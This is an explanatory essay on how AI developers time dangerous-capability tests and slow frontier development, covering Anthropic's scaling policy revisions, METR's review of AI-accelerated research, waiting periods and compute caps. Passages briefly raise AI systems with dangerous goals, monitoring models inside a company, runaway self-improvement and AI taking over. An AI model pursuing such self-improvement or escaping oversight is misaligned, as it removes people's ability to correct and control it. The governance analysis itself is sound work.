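One way around this is to set an alarm well below the dangerous level. The gap has to cover growth both between tests and while the safeguard is being built. If tests run every three months and the safeguard takes six months to build, the gap has to cover nine months of growth, which is 4.8-fold if ability doubles every four months. If it doubles every two months, the gap has to be almost 23-fold. An alarm set that low will go off for many models that are far from dangerous, and staff may learn to ignore it.

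### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the longest record of how such promises fare. The first version, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months. Anthropic aimed to set the warning thresholds at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so that a model that grew fourfold between tests would still have a 1.5-fold margin.

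When progress speeds up, test intervals based on compute shorten without anyone rewriting the policy, unlike calendar intervals. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise takes a little over seven months, so the three-month rule applies first. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the same rise takes about three and a half months. However, developers can only estimate effective compute.

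In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six, in the same announcement that disclosed it had finished a round of tests three days late. With a four-month doubling time, a three-day delay allows less than 2% of extra growth, whereas the longer interval raises the maximum growth between tests from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold. The new interval therefore mattered far more than the delay, which attracted attention because it broke a rule. Anthropic kept the compute rule but loosened it. According to METR, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment, and a model needed full testing only if it was at least four times ahead in effective compute or had accumulated six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

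Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. The company also promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3, so that it would always know its next set of duties before it had to meet them. This was sensible, since safeguards take time to build and engineers can't start on one that nobody has specified.

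Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It had not published the full definition of ASL-4 that the 2023 version of its policy promised. The policy by then gave capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the promised "warning sign" tests. A spokesperson told a journalist that the 2023 version was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards and that the 2026 version no longer mentions them.

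Anthropic's handling of ASL-3 was more impressive. It turned on the protections for Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological weapons. This approach reduces overshoot, because the duty starts when the tests become ambiguous rather than when the evidence is conclusive. It worked only because the protections were ready, about 20 months after Anthropic first published its policy. If the company had waited for a positive test before starting work on them, and the work had taken close to that long, its models would have improved many times over in the meantime.

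Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand. The new wording excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. According to Anthropic's version history, the previous wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. The change came just before the standard took effect, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old version. The company may have been correcting an unrealistic standard.

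Even the unamended policy allowed some leeway. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were, without specifying a number of days.

### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company pausing alone would hand the lead to careless ones, which is a general objection to promises that bind only one developer. Its other reason, which is specific to triggers, was that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

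This is a serious problem, because the arrangement relies on the developer to report honestly on a test it would prefer its model to fail. thezvi relays the reply that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure abilities accurately when a pause depends on the result, its experiment in governing itself has failed, though it has at least recognised the problem. Anthropic could have kept the pause and had someone else do the measuring. It argued that no well-established organisations existed to do wider outside reviews, and Williams and Freund reply that it could have helped to create them by committing to work with them.

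The old commitment was also weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version broadened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. That condition would probably have been easy to meet because the leading companies follow one another so closely.

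Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, first viewed the change negatively but became more favourable. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but they still think the change makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

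thezvi is more critical, partly because of what disappeared along with the pause. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to prepare procedures for pausing training and to run exercises in using them. He worries that a company without that preparation won't seriously consider stopping. He also notes that the compute checkpoints have gone, and that reports every three to six months are infrequent when new models come out about every two. The second complaint is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also owes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The loss of the compute checkpoints matters more. Of the old testing rules, they were the ones that would have tightened automatically when progress accelerated.

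### How other developers time their tests

METR's comparison of safety frameworks, last updated in December 2025, shows that developers have chosen quite different moments to test.

| Developer | When it tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before external release of a frontier model, and for major new agents, including those used only internally |
| Google DeepMind | At the first external release, and for later versions with a material increase in performance |
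| Microsoft | During and after pretraining, before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |

OpenAI ties its tests mostly to deployment, so the interval between them depends on its release schedule. If a release slips by four months, the main test can slip with it while the company's best internal model keeps improving. Two provisions limit this. OpenAI's policy also covers internal agents that substantially extend the frontier, and the company will select a checkpoint for testing during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. In August 2026, it used such early evidence to restrict work on Astra over possible critical hacking abilities before it had a finished model to release. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do.

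In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The later wording quoted by METR omits these numbers and provides for risk assessment at "various moments" in development. For example, tests might happen at the end of a pretraining or post-training run, in which case a delay to the run would also delay the test. Naver, a South Korean company well behind the frontier, now has the rule that most resembles Anthropic's original one.

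### A threshold for AI research

Most triggers concern what a model could help an outsider do, but Anthropic's AI-research threshold concerns what its models do for Anthropic. If AI speeds up AI development, the time between generations of models can shrink, leaving people less time to design safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) adds that such acceleration could upset the balance of power between nations, and could be catastrophic if the AI systems doing the research had dangerous goals.

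Anthropic has moved this threshold several times. In March 2025 it separated two levels. The lower one was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, and Anthropic would then have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in the rate of progress. Version 3 kept only the higher level, defined as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and dropped the promise of an affirmative case. thezvi wanted an intermediate threshold, because so much could happen before a company reached the higher one.

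Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy's threshold can be met in two ways. One requires a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress across models, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

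A doubling in the pace of overall AI progress is a demanding standard. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that researchers must be working about ten times faster by the time it happens. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so to double the total through methods alone, researchers have to improve those methods perhaps two to three times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow just because they have more ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods, or between four and nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten.

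Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about twelve times in October, but they used emoji votes in Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. None of these figures measures progress in AI itself, but if Cotra is even roughly right, a company could hand over much of its research to AI well before reaching this threshold. The lower threshold that Anthropic removed would have been more likely to give an early warning.

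### METR's reviews of the evidence

A company can detect a dangerous ability with a single test, but it needs results from several models to detect a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a benchmark index normally rises one point a month and starts rising two. After two months, the index is only two points above its old trend, which a single unusually good model could explain. After six months, the gap is six points and much more convincing, but the company has spent half a year past the trigger. Testing every quarter would do little to shorten that delay.

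METR's investigation shows how hard the measurement is even with good access. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that between 12 August and 29 October the team saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and spoke to researchers. It didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself. The main analysis put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. A slow stretch before late 2025 may also make the later increase look larger than it is. METR wrote that it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

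Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the results from public models alone are compatible with one sudden jump followed by the old rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change in the trend more likely. An outsider who waits for launches would therefore have found the acceleration later than METR did, or missed it.

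METR also had to decide what caused the acceleration, because the threshold is met only if AI is plausibly responsible for much of it. The team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but judged that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

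Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, accepted that this made the findings harder to check. The redactions may be justified, since publishing methods that speed up a competitor would add to the danger. But the public now has to rely on METR's judgement on a matter where the old system relied on Anthropic's.

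METR had criticised Anthropic's reports on this risk twice. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR thought its argument didn't account for the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

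The second criticism concerned the August report, in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress "by less than a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. "Less than two" was accurate, but a reader could easily have read it as 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

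In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The data can't settle this, because an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is as compatible with 2.1 as with 1.8. Under the approach Anthropic took with Opus 4, in which a company has to act whenever it can't rule out a crossing, Anthropic should have acted on AI research by August at the latest.

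### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the AI-research threshold. As its basis it gave the company's general pace of progress and its expectations of future models, not its observations of current ones. The day before, it had published a system card saying it didn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card assessed a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

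Zinner compared the filing with earlier drafts. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and the declaration followed on 10 November. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

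Counting expected progress is a reasonable response to slow measurement, because benchmarks reveal a faster trend only after researchers have done the work behind it. But it gives up the original advantage of a trigger, which was that nobody had to forecast anything. Forecasts are also harder for outsiders to check than test scores. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. It kept its forecasts for future models, along with other material, out of METR's report.

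Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. If she is right and the crossing came by 15 July, Anthropic declared it 118 days late. At a doubling every two months, ability would grow almost fourfold in that time. If the crossing came later, as most of the researchers think, the overshoot was smaller and may have been zero.

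The declaration lends some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives. The company admitted to crossing a threshold about nine months after it removed the threat of a pause, and it might have resisted admitting it if that had halted its research. But it may also have been responding to METR's newly published findings, or to American securities law, which, unlike a voluntary safety policy, can make a company liable for misleading investors.

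Admitting that a threshold has been crossed is also easier when little follows from it. Crossing this one commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to watch for threats from people and models inside the company. Those goals already had dates, and the declaration didn't bring any of them forward. In his review of version 3, thezvi objected that such measures guard against theft, misuse and existing bad behaviour, but don't deal with the main danger of automated research, a very rapid gain in capability.

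In the filing, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and that further reports would follow. Twenty days later it postponed its next pretraining run, which its policy did not require.

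## Waiting periods and conditional delays

When Anthropic announced that it was postponing its next pretraining run, it also committed to a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a new frontier model, the company will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. The 14 days start when training ends, so a delay in training postpones the waiting period without shortening it.

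Suppose the hypothetical developer adopts a two-week wait. The wait ends in week 22 if training ends in week 20, as planned, and in week 27 if training ends in week 25. The engineers go without the model for two weeks either way, whereas the same slippage cut the testers' time before launch from eight weeks to three.

A fixed launch date can still fall before the waiting period ends. If training ended in week 27 and the developer launched in week 28, customers would have the model a week before the developer's own researchers could use it to work on its successor. A customer that builds AI could then use the model for its own AI development before the developer did, unless its contract prohibited this.

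### What a waiting period leaves open

The effect of a waiting period depends on when it starts. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's rule, which applies "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". But training has several stages. If the hypothetical developer finishes pretraining in week 17 and post-training in week 25, a two-week wait counted from the end of pretraining ends in week 19, six weeks before the model is finished. Counting from the end of post-training is stricter, but by then engineers may have been doing research with checkpoints for weeks, and Anthropic's rule, read literally, covers only the two weeks after training.

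The rule also depends on which models count. A company that improves a model in ten small steps might decide that no single step advances the frontier.

The 14-day wait bars using the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Staff can still use it for alignment and security work, but many of those tasks also advance capabilities. For example, an agent that makes training software faster helps with both safety experiments and the development of the next model. Amodei describes AI's role in building AI as a spectrum, from models writing code for filtering data, which he calls mundane, to a model building its successor without any human intervention or understanding, which he calls "full RSI". The rule needs a cutoff somewhere in between, and the published wording doesn't specify whether the mundane work must stop during the wait.

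The rule also does not require Anthropic to use the time for testing, or to keep waiting if a test turns out badly. The table applies the earlier formula for finding a flaw, on the assumption that testers search for the entire wait.

| Length of wait | Easy flaw (τ = 1 week) | Moderate flaw (τ = 8 weeks) | Hard flaw (τ = 40 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 86% | 22% | 5% |
| 60 days | Over 99% | 66% | 19% |
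| 90 days | Over 99% | 80% | 27% |

A two-week waiting period is long enough to catch obvious problems but not much else. If testers need the full two weeks to set up their tools, they have no time left to look for problems.

### What Anthropic did in November 2026

A conditional delay lasts until something has been achieved. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining combines a minimum length with a condition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay. According to that passage, Anthropic decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident, or suspected incident, had prompted the delay.

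Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. As with the pause on general releases, late safety work then extends the delay, so the model's weights won't exist before the protections do. The weakness is that Anthropic judges its own progress, and press accounts of the essay give no test for whether it has met the higher standard.

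Anthropic put considerable resources into safety and security work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that several of its most senior capabilities leads are among them, and that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is weak evidence without information on how serious the issues were. Moving people who would otherwise be building the next model is more convincing, because the company gives up some of its capacity to build it.

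Rojas reports that Anthropic also limited internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing. This partly closes the gap left by its pause on general releases.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose. He proposed that American legislation bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and let a qualified agency extend the period substantially. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' wish for new models. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't regard these steps as a disaster, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of anything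 more.

Most of these steps are experiments or first attempts, not permanent commitments. Amodei introduced the 14-day wait "as an experiment" and said it might become longer. Because it is an experiment, Anthropic could also drop it without breaking its word. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

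It may be some time before anyone can judge whether the wait works. If pretraining starts in January and takes a few months, the first wait for that model will come well into 2027. A new version of an existing model might trigger a wait sooner, if Anthropic decides it advances the frontier.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the pause began. So either the pause ended fairly quickly or it allowed OpenAI to keep improving models it had already pretrained.

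On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a post on the same subjects. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that they said OpenAI had taken a similar step to Anthropic's with its next flagship model. She doesn't make clear whether this was the September pause or a new delay.

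In the same post, Altman and Brockman proposed that progress beyond each of a series of capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". If OpenAI applied that condition to itself, a training pause would end when the company demonstrated sufficient safeguards instead of on a set date. How strict the condition would be depends largely on whether the company had to persuade an outside evaluator or only its own managers.

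### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives results for two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

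| Measure | Median delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to the Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day figures are based on the assumption that the wait stays in force throughout the "takeoff", the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, and he calls this generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a real law might achieve less.

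Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

### Why repeating a wait matters

A two-week wait could have a greater effect than a one-time six-week postponement because it recurs with every new model, and each model helps to build the next.

Simple arithmetic gives a feel for this. During a wait research continues with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed the new one would have provided. If the new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days delays the following model by

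delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

If each new model makes research 1.25 times as fast (*g* = 1.25), a 14-day wait delays development by 2.8 days, or about 17 days over six generations of models. If each new model doubles the speed of research, each wait causes a seven-day delay, for a total of 42 days over six generations. The wait therefore has more effect when AI does more of the work, which is when a slowdown is most useful.

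By the same formula, getting one model six weeks late loses 8.4 days when *g* is 1.25. The AI Futures estimate is even lower, at two or three days, probably because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay and can use them once the run starts. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote, which Rojas quotes, that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Losing only two or three days out of 42 would mean that the company makes up nearly all of it. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because Amodei was talking about the delay to Anthropic's model and Lifland was talking about the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

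A wait of a fixed number of days also becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up. Under a 14-day rule, if a company trains a new frontier model every 60 days, its researchers go without the latest one 23% of the time. If it trains one every 30 days, that share rises to 47%. If it trained one every week, they would always be at least two models behind.

Häggström, a mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, made a cruder calculation. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond the company's control, and that no progress would happen during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then give a total delay of 84 days. He regards both assumptions as optimistic and the result as hopelessly inadequate. The second assumption is clearly optimistic, since research doesn't stop during a wait. The AI Futures medians are equivalent to one or two waits rather than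 six.

### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain and are medians of wide distributions. A median delay of two weeks means half of the model's simulated futures have a shorter delay and half a longer one. The milestones have never occurred, so the model cannot be checked against past cases. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the number of days, because it follows from the difference between a repeated restriction and a single one.

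The result also depends on who waits. Suppose Anthropic is ahead and a rival that observes no wait is ten days behind. However long Anthropic waits, it delays the first dangerous model by at most ten days, because the rival will build one by then. This is a reason to require the wait by law, and it is Anthropic's reason for not adopting the 60- to 90-day wait alone.

Häggström rejects that reason. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues instead that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does.

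Whether a short wait is also a bad bet depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose a company has an even chance of being first, which by RogerDearnaley's figures gives a 70% chance of a good outcome overall. If waiting raises the chance of a good outcome when the company is first to 82%, but cuts its chance of being first to 45%, the overall figure is still about 70%. If its chance of being first falls by less than that, the wait is worthwhile. Losing a few days per model seems unlikely to use up much of a lead measured in months, so this argument is stronger against stopping than against a 14-day wait.

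Both waits are shorter than the delay Amodei has said would help. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from the models of the time. They can now, and he believed that "even an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By the AI Futures estimates, a 14-day wait provides two to four weeks of extra time, and the proposed legal wait provides five months at most.

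### What to limit

"Pacing", the usual name for deliberately slowing AI development, has several meanings. Amodei uses it to mean making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, not halting training. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what the word means in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a good one.

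The main disagreement is over what to restrict. A rule could limit how soon a company uses its new models for research, limit how much computing power it spends on research, or require it to convince someone that the model is safe before proceeding.

Amodei, Altman and Brockman all support some version of the last of these. Amodei wants governments to block models that pass capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". The approach usually relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system won't cause serious harm. Like a capability trigger, this approach restricts models according to the danger they pose, whereas a fixed wait delays harmless and dangerous models equally.

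Writing for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to write a safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

He also thinks that blocking dangerous deployments misses other dangers. A thief could steal a company's research methods even if the company never deployed or even built a dangerous model. And a promise to stop later, when AI becomes dangerous, does little to persuade rivals or foreign governments to stop too. Slowing down now is more believable because it requires an immediate sacrifice.

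METR struggled to reach firm conclusions from Anthropic's risk reports, even with unusual access, which lends some support to Westover's claim that the methods are immature. But his own plan has the same problem. He would have governments restrict research while a science of risk assessment develops, and someone would eventually have to judge whether that science was good enough to lift the restrictions. A time limit postpones that judgement, which is useful if people learn something in the meantime.

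Westover's suggested stopgaps are far stricter than anything Anthropic has adopted. One would bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, a wait about 13 times as long as Anthropic's. Another would cap the computing power used for AI research, perhaps at zero or at a tenth of what companies use at the end of 2026.

### Capping research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, makes the fullest case for a cap. Companies would record every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. In its example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. The company would then shift much of the 64% to the other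 two uses. This would be less expensive than leaving chips idle, because the company could use them to sell more to customers.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, by a year. Of the measures here for which the AI Futures Project gives an estimate, only this one reaches the lower end of Amodei's "year or two". Independent modelling would be valuable because the AI Futures Project made all the estimates and favours a much slower pace. Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any particular detail, and that a year would probably still be too short to prevent AI from taking over.

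The hardest part is deciding which jobs count as capabilities research. They would include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety, but admit that a crisp definition is difficult. A waiting period has the same problem, since it also requires separating capabilities research from everything else. A cap set as a share of a company's computing power also loosens as the company grows. A company with 100 units that cuts capabilities research from 64 units to 15, and then triples its chips, can use 45 units for it. Westover's version avoids this by fixing the cap at a tenth of what companies spend at the end of 2026.

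A waiting period and a conditional delay can work together. Amodei's proposals include both a waiting period and a power to block unsafe models, and Lifland supports waiting periods along with mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The hypothetical developer could promise to wait at least 60 days, and longer if the model had not yet passed its tests. The minimum would guarantee the testers time, and the condition would stop the developer from going ahead just because the 60 days were over. The main disagreement is about whether to rely on safety cases now, before anyone knows how to judge them well.

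### Telling a pause from a lull

A company can get credit for a delay that would have happened anyway. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and might be about to spend the time and computing power on post-training, as it normally would next.

Ordinary slippage raises the same suspicion. If chips for Anthropic's next run were already going to arrive four weeks late, a six-week safety delay would set the company back only two more weeks. Companies seldom publish when they plan to start pretraining, so outsiders had no earlier date to compare with the January one.

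There are some good reasons to believe Anthropic. It moved senior staff away from building models, which a company just waiting for chips would have little reason to do. Jacob Young replied to Archimedes that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead. Securities law also discourages that kind of deception. The delay could still have been partly for safety and partly for convenience. Delays with such mixed motives may be the most common kind.

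Outside evaluators could settle the matter if they saw the company's schedule before the delay. Audited figures for computing power would also help, but only if they covered the whole company. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it moved most of the freed chips to other models. Figures for Astra alone would have suggested a dramatic pause when OpenAI's research as a whole had hardly paused.
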